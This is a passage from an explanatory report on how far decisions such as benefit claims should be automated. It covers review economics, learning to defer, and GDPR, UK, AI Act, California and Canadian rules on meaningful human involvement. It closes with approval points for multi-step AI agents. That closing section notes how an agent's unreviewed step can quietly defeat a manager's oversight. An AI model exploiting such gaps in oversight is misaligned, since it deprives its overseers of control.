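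Endsley also argued that the lumberjack effect concerns probabilities, so a few experiments that don't find it cannot refute it. That is correct, but the hypothesis then needs to specify where the effect should be strong and where it should be weak. She named two such conditions. Higher levels of automation do more harm in continuous control tasks, such as steering, and when other tasks compete for a person's attention. The nuclear crews were working through a checklist, which she considered less prone to the problem. (Jamieson and Skraaning rejected her claim that they had no competing tasks.)

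### From control rooms to case files

If Endsley is right about checklists, the effect should also be weaker in a benefits office, where caseworkers apply the same rules to one claim after another. A claim doesn't change while someone reads it, and a caseworker can decide it without knowing what happened in earlier claims. If the office's system stops working after a year of settling claims, she has to start with an unfamiliar file, but she would have done the same if the system had never existed.

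She does need to know the state of the system that prepared the file, such as whether the scanner is working. Someone who prepares files herself would probably notice a broken scanner within a day, but someone who only approves refusals might not. This kind of situation awareness applies to office work too, and it concerns the whole process more than the individual claim.

Loss of skill may carry over to offices even better, but these experiments provide little evidence about it. The students had learned the task only a few hours earlier, so they had no long-standing skill to lose. A caseworker may have done nothing but approve recommendations for three years. The effect in an office could therefore start out smaller than in the laboratory and become larger after several years.

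A sudden breakdown would hurt the office mainly because it has too few caseworkers to decide every claim by hand. At 20 minutes a claim, its ten caseworkers could decide only 36% of the month's claims, and the rest would wait. An office that had never automated would need about 28 caseworkers to handle the same load. The more automated office would therefore fall further behind in a breakdown, even if its caseworkers were just as skilled and alert.

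In an office, however, most failures are wrong decisions by a system that keeps running. For example, it may refuse someone it should have paid, and nothing looks unusual. The figures for return to manual control don't cover these errors, because they come from experiments in which the automation stopped completely. Research on how people respond to wrong advice is a better guide.

Much the same is true of a bank's loan decisions, since an officer can usually take another day over a difficult application. Blocking fraudulent card payments is more like working in a control room. Payments arrive constantly, fraudsters change their methods, and a supervisor who has not been following events has to work out what is happening while losses grow. The evidence on the lumberjack effect is therefore more relevant to card fraud than to loans.

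To measure the effect on its own work, an office could randomly assign half of its caseworkers to pre-processing and half to recommendation approval for six months. It could then switch the system off and give everyone the same 100 files, including a few with late holiday pay. If the second group made more mistakes, the difference would show how much skill they had lost by approving recommendations. But with only five caseworkers in each group, one office could detect only a very large difference, so several offices would have to run the test together.

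## How should the degree of automation be chosen?

Organisations often divide work between people and machines by a simple rule. Inagaki (2003), in *Adaptive Automation*, describes three such rules, which the engineer William Rouse had classified earlier. Designers can give each function to whichever is better at it, automate everything they can and leave people the rest, or automate only where a machine costs less than a person. Inagaki objects that designers who follow the last two rules do not consider the people who do the remaining work, and may leave them unsure what they are responsible for. Comparing abilities is better, but designers rarely have the data to do this for a specific task.

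All three rules also fix the division of work permanently. Airline pilots usually navigate by hand during takeoff, often leave navigation to the automation while cruising, and may take part of it back for the landing. No fixed division would work for the whole flight, so a designer has to decide whether the human or the machine does each job, and when.

### A procedure for designers

Parasuraman and colleagues offered a more careful method together with their four-stage model. The designer chooses which stages to automate and sets a provisional level for each. The primary test is how this design would affect the people who work with it. Parasuraman's article *Designing automation for human use* names four effects to check: workload, situation awareness, skill loss and complacency (too little checking of a system that usually works). If the design does badly, the designer changes the levels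 and tries again. Once it passes, she applies the secondary criteria, which include the system's reliability and the consequences of a wrong decision or action.

Mackeprang, Müller-Birn and Stauss (2019) explain in *Discovering the Sweet Spot of Human—Computer Configurations* that the designer can recommend a lower and an upper limit for the level of automation.

In the benefits office, a designer might start by fully automating acquisition and analysis and having the system draft a decision for a caseworker to approve. The drafts would look doubtful under the primary test, because caseworkers would soon stop opening files. She might therefore replace the draft with a list of options for every claim that has an attachment. Next, she considers reliability and cost, and finds that wrongful refusals do much more harm than wrongful payments. The final design could pay simple claims automatically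 but require a caseworker for every refusal.

A high level of automation is sometimes safer. In 1995 a Boeing 757 crashed near Cali, Colombia. The pilots began to climb as soon as an alarm warned them of the ground ahead, but forgot to retract the speed brake. Inagaki argues that automatic retraction could have prevented the crash, since pilots would hardly ever want full thrust and the speed brake together.

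The procedure depends on predicting how people will perform, and researchers still disagree about this for experts doing complex work. It is therefore safer to build several versions of a system and test them with the people who will use it. Mackeprang and colleagues did this with a tool for extracting information from people's written ideas, aiming for good results with little human effort.

The procedure also doesn't determine how much awareness or skill an office should give up for faster decisions. The FAA, the US aviation regulator, avoids that question in a design standard that allows automation only if it improves performance without reducing human involvement or situation awareness. Read literally, the standard would rule out most automation, because a machine that takes over work nearly always reduces human involvement. A designer who accepts less involvement or awareness in return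 for better performance needs a way to compare the loss with the gain.

### Comparing a person with a machine

*Human versus automation in responding to failures* (Sheridan and Parasuraman, 2000) proposes comparing the person and the machine by expected value, the average result over many cases. The method is for detection tasks, such as noticing a fault or finding an ineligible claim. The designer needs to know how often the person and the machine each miss problems and raise false alarms, how common the problem is, and how much good a right decision does and how much harm a wrong one does. The method assumes that this good and harm are the same whoever decides.

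If right decisions cost nothing, the expected loss per case is:

share of cases with the problem × miss rate × cost of a miss + share without it × false-alarm rate × cost of a false alarm

With its threshold at 80, the benefits office's system pays 100 of the 500 ineligible claims and refuses 600 of the 9,500 eligible ones. Suppose that caseworkers with enough time to read every file would pay 150 ineligible claims and refuse 190 eligible ones. Compared with them, the system makes 50 fewer wrongful payments but 410 more wrongful refusals. It is the better choice only if a wrongful payment does more than 8.2 times as much harm as a wrongful refusal.

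The answer also depends on how common ineligible claims are. If 2,000 of the 10,000 were ineligible and all the rates stayed the same, the system would be the better choice once a wrongful payment was considered about 1.7 times as bad as a wrongful refusal. The same software could therefore suit one benefit but not another.

### When a review is worth its cost

Most offices that already have a system face a different choice, which is whether to add a person who reviews its recommendations. The earlier formula for review errors can answer this once it includes costs. As before, *e* is the share of recommendations that are wrong, *c* the share of those that the reviewer corrects, and *f* the share of right ones that she overturns. Let *L*₁ be the loss from an uncorrected error and *L*₂ the loss from a wrong override. Review pays if:

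*c* × *e* × *L*₁ − *f* × (1 − *e*) × *L*₂ > cost of a review

Suppose the system is wrong in 2% of cases, and the caseworker corrects half of its errors and overturns 0.5% of its right answers. A wrong override costs 500 euros and a review costs 4 euros, which pays for about seven minutes of her time. If an uncorrected error costs 2,000 euros, perhaps because the claimant falls behind with the rent, the gain per review is:

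0.5 × 0.02 × 2,000 − 0.005 × 0.98 × 500 = 17.55 euros

The review is clearly worth its cost of 4 euros per claim. If an uncorrected error costs only 300 euros, the gain falls to 0.55 euros per claim, and the office loses 34,500 euros a month by reviewing all 10,000 claims. The review breaks even when an error costs 645 euros.

An office should repeat this calculation regularly, because *e* can change without anyone noticing. *Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection in Automated Decision Aids* (Tan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studies systems that become less reliable without raising any alert, so operators have to infer the change from occasional errors. If the error rate in the benefits office rose from 2% to 5%, reviewing every claim would gain the office 5.13 euros per review, even if each error cost only 300 euros.

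### Reviewing only the uncertain cases

The office doesn't have to choose between reviewing everything and reviewing nothing. Many systems produce a measure of confidence with each recommendation. Suppose the least certain 20% of claims contain 80% of the errors. In that group 8% of recommendations are wrong, compared with 0.5% among the rest. With an error still costing 300 euros, the results are as follows:

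| Claims reviewed | Share wrong | Gain per review, before its cost | Monthly result after the cost of review |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 10,000 | 2% | 0.55 euros | −34,500 euros |
| The least certain 2,000 | 8% | 9.70 euros | +11,400 euros |
| The other 8,000 | 0.5% | −1.74 euros | −45,900 euros |

Reviewing the confident cases would add errors even if it cost nothing, because the caseworker would change about 40 right decisions to wrong ones and correct only 20 wrong ones. Selective review therefore leaves 129 wrong decisions, compared with 149 if the caseworker reviews every case.

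The office should also consider what is at stake. Even in the confident group, a review is worth its cost if an error would cost more than about 2,600 euros. It may be more important to review a confident recommendation to stop someone's entire income than an uncertain one about a small supplement.

### Learning to defer

A rule that hands a person every case in which the model's confidence is below a set level ignores whether the person would do any better. Learning to defer trains a model to take this into account. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) traces the method to C. K. Chow's 1957 work on programs that can decline to answer. In 2018, David Madras and colleagues extended the idea to include the accuracy of the person who then decides.

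If all errors are equally bad and the person's time doesn't matter, the best rule is to pass a case to the person when they are at least as likely as the model to be right. Suppose the model is 70% sure about each of two claims. Caseworkers get 85% of claims like the first one right, so it should go to them. The second involves a complicated calculation that they get right only 60% of the time, so it should be left to the model. A rule that passed on every claim below 80% confidence would send both to caseworkers.

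To learn when to defer to a person, the model needs past cases with both the right answer and the answer a person gave. In a common version, it has one output for each possible answer and an extra one for deferring. Training strengthens the output for the right answer in every case, and strengthens the deferring output only in cases where the person was right. The trained model passes a case to a person if the deferring output is at least as strong as every other output.

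Most such models assume that a person's accuracy never changes. Mou and colleagues cite a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms. Their specificity, the share of healthy patients correctly cleared, fell from about 83% in the early morning to 72% in the late morning. Mou and colleagues' model also takes into account whether the person's recent answers were right, and in their tests it did better than standard learning to defer. However, those tests used simulated people, and an office rarely finds out quickly whether a caseworker was right.

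The method does not catch errors that the model makes with high confidence, because those cases never reach a person. A model that cannot read the employer's letter is likely to classify the claim with the late holiday pay as ineligible with high confidence, and to do the same for every other claimant in the same position.

Researchers try to make models calibrated, so that recommendations made with 95% confidence are right 95% of the time. Calibration helps, but a model can be calibrated on average and still be wrong about nearly everyone in a small group. Selective review has the same weakness. With the figures above, it is no longer worthwhile if the least certain fifth of claims contains less than about 43% of the errors. To check this, the office has to audit a large random sample of high-confidence decisions, because errors among them are rare.

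### A test with fact-checkers

In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) tested these ideas in an online experiment where people without special training judged whether statements were true. An AI model gave each statement a probability of being true. If that probability is 95% and the model is calibrated, automation will be right 95% of the time. The researchers measured how often people were right when shown each probability. The best design was to automate wherever people did worse than the AI alone.

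This happened when the AI was confident. People made less effort in those cases, but the larger problem was that they trusted their own judgment too much and followed the AI too little. The best design therefore automated the cases where the AI was confident and gave people the uncertain ones along with the AI's assessment. It clearly did better than full automation, so involving people helped.

The researchers then compared five designs in a further round, and predicted their accuracy to within 1.6 percentage points. Showing people the AI's assessment made hardly any difference once the cases the AI was confident about were automated. It helped significantly when people had to decide every case, and a three-way signal such as "likely false", "uncertain" or "likely true" worked about as well as the exact probability. In an earlier radiology experiment, Agarwal, Moehring and Rajpurkar similarly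 concluded that the best design would usually give a case either to a person or to the AI, and rarely to a person with AI help, unless people's mistakes in using AI could be corrected.

This is good evidence for dividing cases by confidence, at least for short tasks with a clear right answer. It is weaker evidence for a benefits office. The analysis assumes that the AI is calibrated, but confident errors in a small group would undermine that assumption. Accuracy was also the design's only goal. It left out people's time, though counting it would favour more automation, and it treated all errors as equally bad.

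Better AI also changes the best degree of automation. The experiment used GPT-4o, a leading model in mid-2024. The researchers estimate that with GPT-5.6 Sol, a frontier model from 2026, the best design would give people a much smaller but still substantial share of the cases, and would be only negligibly more accurate than full automation. They based this estimate on the old data on people, not on a new experiment. The statements also come from a public database, so the newer model may have seen some of them in training. Still, the estimate suggests that accuracy alone will be a weaker reason for keeping people involved in tasks like this one.

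### What the calculation leaves out

Some writers base the degree of automation on the nature of the decision. Ivanov (2022), in *Automated decision-making*, recommends leaving people out of the loop for quick, standardised, frequent decisions where an error does little harm. Afroogh, Varshney and D'Cruz (2025), in *A Task-Driven Human-AI Collaboration*, also assign the AI's role according to the task's risk and complexity. Much of this follows from weighing the effort of review against the expected harm from errors, since review is seldom worthwhile when errors are rare and minor.

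Ivanov goes further, however, and argues that people should take part in complex, uncertain decisions with significant ethical issues, and should themselves make the decisions that require high transparency. The point about transparency is doubtful as a general claim, because a simple published rule can be easier to dispute than a manager's overall impression.

Two other omissions are costs that the office could add, and one of these is the loss of skill. If each of the ten caseworkers decides 30 claims a month by hand to stay in practice, the work takes 100 hours in total and costs about 3,300 euros, less than a third of the 11,400 euros that selective review gains.

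The other is that a system's errors can be correlated, so that many cases go wrong together for the same reason. Suppose one system makes 200 unrelated errors every month. Another makes 100 errors in a normal month, but in one month out of 100 it gets all 10,000 claims wrong. Both average about 200 errors a month, so they are equal under the formula. But in the bad month appeals would overwhelm the ten caseworkers, and each error would take much longer to correct. The loss from an error, *L*₁, therefore rises with the number of simultaneous errors. Robodebt's averaging rule affected hundreds of thousands of debts in this way. Caseworkers make mistakes too, but they are less likely to all make the same one, and a claimant who applies again may meet somebody who knows the rule on arrears.

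A right to a human hearing is harder to express as a cost. A hearing can correct errors, for instance when the claimant explains her holiday pay, and that benefit belongs in *c*. But many people would say that an office owes someone a chance to explain herself before it takes away her income, even if the explanation changes nothing. Legitimacy raises a similar problem, because it concerns whether people have good reason to accept a decision that goes against them, and part of that reason may be that an official made it and has to answer for it.

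### Should these grounds override expected cost?

The best argument for letting them do so is that the errors fall on a few people. Leaving the 8,000 confident claims unreviewed saves money for the public as a whole, but about 40 people receive wrong decisions. They never agreed to this, and a benefit on average is no reason for them to accept it. The office also chooses the value of *L*₁ itself, and if it counts only its own expenses and not the claimant's unpaid rent, almost any review will look wasteful. Finally, a right that applies only when it saves money does not protect claimants when they need it most.

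But human involvement can harm the people it is meant to protect. On the figures above, a caseworker who reviewed the 8,000 claims the system was confident about would leave about 20 more wrong decisions than if she had not reviewed them. Reviewing all 10,000 claims would also take the team's whole 1,200 hours, which it could otherwise spend on the difficult ones. Human decisions are not necessarily fairer either, as Amsterdam found when it analysed its own caseworkers' decisions. If the requirement only leads to someone approving refusals without reading them, the claimant gets neither a hearing nor a better decision.

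These objections to reviewing everything are much weaker against offering a hearing to people who ask for one. Suppose the system refuses 500 claims a month, and one in five of those claimants wants to speak to a caseworker for half an hour. The hearings would take 50 hours and cost about 1,700 euros a month. A reasonable approach is to settle such guarantees first, then use expected cost to choose among the designs that provide them. Some laws also set requirements based on a system's level of risk, regardless of the office's own calculation. The office should still work out what each guarantee costs, since a cheaper version may protect people just as well. For the woman with the late holiday pay, half an hour is enough if the caseworker has the employer's letter and the power to pay the claim.

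## When does a person's part in a decision count in law?

A claimant's right to an explanation or a hearing can depend on whether the law treats a person or a machine as having made the decision. Under EU and British data protection law, that depends on whether a person took a real part in the decision, which lawyers call meaningful human involvement, or only a nominal one. The EU's AI Act and Canada's rules for federal departments start instead from the system's purpose or the harm it could do. The same benefits office can therefore be covered by one law and not by another.

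### "Solely" automated decisions

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them to a similar extent. Refusing someone a benefit clearly has such effects. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the EU described this right as a prohibition in principle, which applies even if the person never invokes it.

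An organisation may still fully automate such a decision if a contract with the person makes it necessary, if she has explicitly consented, or if a law authorises it and protects her interests. A benefits office has no contract with its claimants, and the validity of consent from someone who needs money for rent is doubtful, so the office would normally need such a law. According to the Court, that law must at least let people obtain human intervention, give their point of view and challenge the decision.

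Read literally, the word "solely" in Article 22 would exempt any decision that involved one human click. National data protection regulators rejected this reading in joint EU guidelines of 2018, which state that an organisation cannot avoid the article by fabricating human involvement. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data.

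The caseworker who sees only a score of 87, a summary and a draft refusal would probably fail this test. She has some authority, since she can return the claim for manual handling, and she may know the rules on arrears well. But she hasn't considered the employer's letter, which is relevant. If she read the letter before deciding, the same software would support a human decision.

Article 22 applies to each decision separately, so an office can make both human and solely automated decisions on the same day. When the faulty update produced 100 refusals overnight, a caseworker with a 24-hour veto could read 24 of them. Those 24 may count as human decisions, but the other 76 are solely automated. So are the 9,000 payments a month that the office makes because its filter did not flag the claims, as Article 22 has no exception for favourable decisions.

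### When a score is the decision

*OQ v Land Hessen* is better known as the SCHUFA case, after a German credit agency. SCHUFA scores people on how likely they are to meet their payment commitments, and sends the scores to lenders and other clients. A lender refused OQ a loan after SCHUFA sent it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA for her data and wanted some of it erased. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It added that its clients made the actual decisions.

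The data protection authority of Hesse declined to intervene, and OQ went to the administrative court in Wiesbaden. That court asked the Court of Justice whether calculating a score can itself be an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it.

The Court of Justice said yes, holding that the word "decision" is broad enough to cover the result of a credit calculation. The calculation was also solely automated because it was profiling, which is the automated evaluation of personal aspects such as someone's economic situation or reliability. It affected people significantly because an insufficient score almost always led to a refusal. An agency that calculates a score therefore makes a decision under Article 22 when that score plays a determining role in granting credit.

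Part of the Court's reasoning was practical. If only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain its calculation. The bank would have to explain it but generally doesn't have the information, so OQ would have no right to an explanation from the company able to give one.

The Court of Justice made no finding of its own about how bank employees behave. It didn't need one, because it applied the word "solely" to the scoring and not to the bank's handling of the application. Some summaries suggest otherwise. TLT's *SCHUFA case*, a law firm's account, reports that the Court deduced from the pattern of refusals that the bank had drawn strongly on the score. But the phrase about drawing strongly on the score was already in the Wiesbaden court's question, and the statement about refusals came from that court's findings of fact. Verfassungsblog (2023) correctly notes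 that the Court of Justice relied on this description.

Boardman points out in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions* that the legal duties therefore fall on the credit agency as well as the lender. This is awkward for an agency because its obligations depend on how its clients use the score. It also means that pre-processing, a fairly low degree of automation, can count in law as an automated decision.

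The judgment doesn't specify how much reliance is "strong", and a high rate of agreement is ambiguous evidence of it. Suppose an outside supplier scores claims for the benefits office, and caseworkers refuse 97 of every 100 claims that score above 80. The score hardly influenced them if they would have refused 95 of the same claims without seeing it, but it determined many of the results if they would have refused only 60. To find out, the office could hide the score for a random sample of claims.

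It is also unclear how far the judgment extends to an office that calculates its own scores. The Court was concerned about a gap that arises when three parties are involved, and an office that both scores and decides can explain both steps itself. But the broad meaning of "decision" might still cover its scores.

### Proposals to amend Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law. The new version would set out when organisations may automate a decision, whereas the current one begins with a person's right not to be subject to an automated decision. It would also clarify that automation can be necessary for a contract even if a human could have made the decision. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, criticised the move away from a prohibition with limited exceptions and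 warned that human intervention could become a formality.

The member states seem to have had doubts too. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) found that an early compromise in the Council, where national governments negotiate, appeared to drop the change to Article 22's structure. According to Agence Europe's *Cyprus Presidency of EU Council presents revised proposal on simplification of GDPR*, a revised text in May restated the right not to be subject to automated processing except under certain conditions. In Parliament, a draft report from two committees largely kept the safeguards on automated decisions proposed in an earlier draft, as MLex reported in *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026).

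The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026. But Parliament still had no position, so the two sides could not begin to negotiate (Rijo, 2026, *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*). Until they agree on a text, Article 22 applies as it stands.

The Commission's two changes would mainly affect what an organisation may do once a decision counts as automated, and would not alter what counts as a human decision. A bank, for example, could more easily defend automatic loan refusals as necessary for a contract, even if it employs people who could assess the applications.

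### The British test

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR when it left the EU but has since replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D. Erskine-Fox explains in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* that the new articles took effect on 5 February 2026 and do not apply retroactively. They replace a general prohibition with a more permissive approach based on safeguards.

Under Article 22A, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Parliament wrote into the statute roughly how regulators had already interpreted "solely". An organisation applying the test must also consider how far profiling led to the decision.

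Article 22B keeps strict limits on automated decisions that use especially sensitive data, such as health information. For other significant decisions, Article 22C requires the organisation to tell people about the decision and let them comment on it, obtain human intervention and contest it. Article 22D lets a minister specify by regulation what does or does not count as meaningful involvement, so a future government could change this definition without a new act of Parliament.

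The benefits office could automate the refusal of an ordinary income claim if it provided the safeguards and had the usual legal powers to decide claims. But sickness benefit claims depend on medical data, so the office would need one of a few narrow grounds to automate their refusal.

The Information Commissioner published draft guidance on the new rules, *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), on 31 March. The consultation closed on 29 May, and no final version seems to have appeared since. According to *New ICO guidance on ADM*, a summary by the law firm Slaughter and May, human involvement has to be active and not tokenistic, and the reviewer needs enough training to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks. The reviewer also has to be involved before the organisation applies the decision to anyone, and ad hoc spot checks are not enough.

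On this view, the office may learn a lot about its error rate by auditing 299 decisions, but the audit doesn't make the other 9,701 decisions human. A power to veto a refusal counts only if somebody looks at the refusal before it takes effect. A caseworker who reopens a claim after an appeal provides one of the safeguards for automated decisions, but the original decision remains automated.

Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance* reports that the draft also excludes fully automatic systems that merely apply rules already set by a human, such as one that accepts or declines payment cards by type. The exclusion is sensible for payment cards but could be risky if agencies read it broadly. Robodebt's income averaging was also a rule that people had set in advance, and it produced hundreds of thousands of unlawful debts.

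The SCHUFA judgment came after Brexit, so it does not bind British courts, although they may take it into account. British law is therefore less certain than EU law on whether a score can itself be the decision.

### The AI Act starts from the purpose

The EU's AI Act lists high-risk uses of AI, including recruitment, credit scoring and deciding who is eligible for essential public benefits. A system for one of these uses can be high-risk even if a person carefully makes every final decision.

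Article 6(3) exempts a listed system that poses no significant risk of harm, which includes not materially influencing the outcome of a decision. The system also has to fit at least one of four descriptions:

- it performs a narrow procedural task, such as sorting incoming documents into categories
- it improves the result of work that a person has already completed, such as the wording of a letter
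- it looks for patterns or deviations in earlier human decisions, without replacing or influencing them unless a person properly reviews the matter
- it prepares for an assessment, for instance by indexing, searching or translating documents

A listed system that profiles people is always high-risk. A pre-processing program that translates the employer's letter or files it under the right claim would probably be exempt, but one that gives the claimant a risk score would not, because it evaluates her personally. A program that summarises the file is harder to classify. Its supplier could call the summary preparatory, but a summary that left out the employer's letter might well influence the outcome. The supplier makes this assessment itself and has to document it.

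The AI Act applies only to AI systems, a term that excludes programs that only carry out rules written by people. A fixed rule that refuses everyone above an income limit can therefore fall outside the Act while Article 22 of the GDPR still applies.

Article 14 requires suppliers to design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them. These people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. Organisations that use these systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. But Article 14 doesn't generally require anyone to approve each decision, so supervised automation remains possible.

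It is stricter about systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. With some exceptions for police and border work, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The second check stops more false matches but also rejects more true ones, as in the benefits office when either of two people can overturn a recommendation. This is worthwhile when a false match can lead to a wrongful arrest.

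None of these high-risk duties apply yet. The AI part of the omnibus package postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that have their own safety laws, such as medical devices. That part was adopted on 29 June 2026, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules*.

### California and Canada

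California's privacy regulations cover technology that replaces or "substantially replaces" human decision-making in areas such as lending, housing, education, employment and health care. They apply to businesses above a certain size, so a bank may have to follow them but a public benefits office does not. Companies that already use such technology have until 1 January 2027 to comply.

Technology substantially replaces a human decision if a business uses its output without human involvement. To count as involved, a person must know how to interpret the output, analyse it together with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. European regulators set a very similar test in 2018. If nobody meets these conditions, the business must give notice beforehand, explain the decision on request and usually let people opt out. It can often avoid the opt-out by offering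 an appeal to a person who can overturn the decision.

An earlier draft also covered technology that "substantially facilitates" a human decision, such as a score that a reviewer uses as a primary factor, but California's privacy agency removed this category in 2025. The rules therefore do not cover a bank employee who relies heavily on a score but also analyses the rest of the application. After SCHUFA, the same score could count as a decision in the EU.

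California also has a September 2026 law on firing by AI alone. The practical effect of any such law depends on how much a manager must do before the AI no longer counts as acting alone. If a signature were enough, an employer could comply through recommendation approval and change very little.

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making sets requirements for federal departments according to how much a decision could affect people. A department fills in a questionnaire, and the score puts the system at one of four impact levels, from level I for minor, brief and reversible effects to level IV for very serious and irreversible ones. At levels I and II the system may decide without direct human involvement. At levels III and IV a person must make the final decision, so recommendation approval is the highest degree of automation allowed.

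The questionnaire also gives credit for precautions, which can lower a system's level. A raw score above 50% of the maximum puts a system at level III. If the department earns at least 80% of the available points for precautions such as consultation and data checks, the tool deducts 15% from the raw score. A system with a raw score of 58% then falls below 50% and moves to level II. Good precautions reduce risk, but in this case they would also remove the requirement for a person to make the final decision, even though a wrong refusal might harm a claimant just as much.

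### What would show real involvement?

An office that claims a person made the decision needs evidence. The EDPS's 2025 report and May 2026 checklist have broader aims than this legal test, but together they suggest what evidence to look for.

| Part of the test | Evidence of a real part | Evidence of a nominal part |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | Explicit permission to override the system or halt it without reprisal; a record of overrides that took effect | Managers question every override but no approvals |
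| Competence | Training in which the caseworker saw the system fail; planted errors that she caught | She does not know which documents the score leaves out |
| Actual consideration | A log showing that she opened the relevant documents; findings she entered before seeing the recommendation | Hundreds of approvals within seconds; the same pasted reason on every file |

No single piece of evidence is enough. A log may show that the caseworker had the employer's letter open for nine seconds, but not that she understood it. Written permission means little if her colleagues have learned that people who use it don't get promoted. Planted errors are more informative because they test what she does, although none of these laws specifies how many she must catch.

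The tests do not set a minimum rate of disagreement. A caseworker who reads 100 files properly and agrees with the system every time has taken a real part in all 100 decisions.

### Do these tests reward a nominal reviewer?

If human involvement exempts an office from duties, the office has a reason to keep that involvement as brief as possible. For the system that refuses 500 claims a month, hearings on request would take 50 hours. A caseworker could approve every refusal in about six hours, at 43 seconds each, while checking them properly, at 20 minutes each, would take 167. If the quick approvals counted as human involvement, the office would save 44 hours by replacing the hearings with them. Claimants would lose their rights under Article 22 and gain almost nothing, though they might still have an ordinary right of appeal.

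The legal tests are written to prevent token human involvement from counting, and courts can enforce them. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal treated Uber's decisions to deactivate some drivers' accounts as solely automated. Uber said its employees had been involved, but it had not shown that their part was much more than symbolic. The GDPR also requires organisations to demonstrate that they comply, so a claimant should not have to prove how long a caseworker looked at her file.

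But someone first has to raise the question. An office that classifies its decisions as human may not tell claimants that a system was involved, because the GDPR's specific duty to explain the logic of a decision applies to automated decisions. The claimant with the late holiday pay would receive a letter with a caseworker's name on it and have no reason to suspect that nobody had read her attachment. The ICO (2026) acknowledges in a draft impact assessment that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

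Rules based on a system's purpose or potential harm are harder to avoid by adding a human reviewer, since the reviewer doesn't change what the system is for. A supplier may still describe a summary that influences decisions as merely preparatory, and a department may answer a questionnaire in its own favour. Outsiders can check these claims against the documentation more easily than they can check how carefully a caseworker reviewed a case, because attention leaves few traces.

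A more direct solution is to give people the same basic rights whether or not a human took part in the decision. Article 86 of the AI Act partly does this. It gives people a right to an explanation of significant decisions that rely on the output of most listed high-risk systems, even if a human made them. If a right to a hearing worked the same way, an office could not avoid hearings by adding a nominal reviewer. But the office would also have less reason to pay for real reviews, so the law might still need to require them for the most serious decisions.

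Even a review that meets the legal tests of authority, competence and attention does not guarantee better decisions. A caseworker could pass all three and still raise the error rate by overriding an accurate system.

The table below compares the regimes' rules for decisions with serious effects. The AI Act column applies to an AI system for a listed use, the California column to a private business, and the Canadian column to a decision at impact level III or IV.

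| Degree | GDPR | United Kingdom | EU AI Act, once its high-risk duties apply | California | Canada |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data presentation | Human decision | Human decision | Usually exempt | Human decision | Allowed |
| Pre-processing | Usually a human decision, but a score can be the decision if others draw strongly on it | Usually a human decision; SCHUFA not binding | High-risk if it profiles people; indexing and translation usually exempt | Human decision if the person also analyses other relevant information | Allowed |
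| Option selection | Human decision if the person really considers the case | Human decision if her involvement is meaningful | High-risk if it profiles people or materially influences the outcome | Human decision if she can interpret, analyse and change the result | Allowed |
| Recommendation approval | Automated if approval is nominal | Automated if approval is nominal | High-risk, even with careful approval | Automated if approval is nominal | Allowed if a person makes the final decision |
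| Supervised automation | Prohibited without an exception; safeguards required | Allowed with safeguards; strict limits for sensitive data | High-risk; allowed with effective oversight | Allowed with notice, explanation and usually an opt-out or appeal | Not allowed; possible at levels I and II |

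## How do the degrees apply to AI agents that act in many steps?

The five degrees and the legal tests both apply to a single decision, such as whether to refuse a claim. An AI agent carries out a task in many steps, such as running code or using websites, and makes a small decision at almost every one. Within one task, a person can take a real part in some of these decisions and no part in others.

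Companies define agents differently. In the definitions quoted in *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026), OpenAI stresses that the system accomplishes tasks independently, while Anthropic stresses that the model directs its own process and use of tools. Under both definitions, the system chooses at least some of the steps itself.

### Where a person can approve

Suppose the benefits office discovers its mistake about late holiday pay. A manager tells an agent to find out which of last month's 500 refusals resulted from it, correct the records and write to the claimants. The agent takes 200 steps. Most are searches and file openings, but ten of them change records or send batches of letters. It ends up with 50 claims. The manager could approve its work at five points:

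| What she approves | Approvals needed | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The goal | 1 | Everything about how the agent pursues it |
| The plan | 1 | Steps that the agent changes later or carries out badly |
| Each action | 200 | She sees one command at a time and loses track of its purpose |
| Only risky actions | 10 | A harmless-looking step that spoils the later ones |
| The finished result | 1, after a lot of reading | Letters that have already gone out; claims the agent missed |

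The fourth row is the least obvious. Suppose the agent restricts its search at step 3 to typed forms, which excludes scanned letters from employers. This changes no record and anyone could undo it, so a rule about risky actions would allow it. The agent would then miss many of the claimants it was supposed to find. The manager might notice the restriction in the plan, but probably not in the result. Checking the 50 claims at 20 minutes each would take her about 17 hours, and she would also have to read some of the other 450 refusals to find the missing ones.

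Combining several approvals therefore makes sense. The manager could set the goal, approve the plan, let the agent search on its own and approve each batch of letters. The plan and the letters would be under recommendation approval and the searches under supervised automation, so no single degree would apply to the whole task.

People who use agents for programming divide the work in a similar way. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's programming agent. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and what counts as finished, but 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change. Each instruction set off about ten actions, and sometimes more than 100. An AI model identified the decisions and judged who had made them, so the percentages are estimates.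 They also give every decision the same weight, although one planning decision can matter more than 20 decisions about files.

### Five roles for the user

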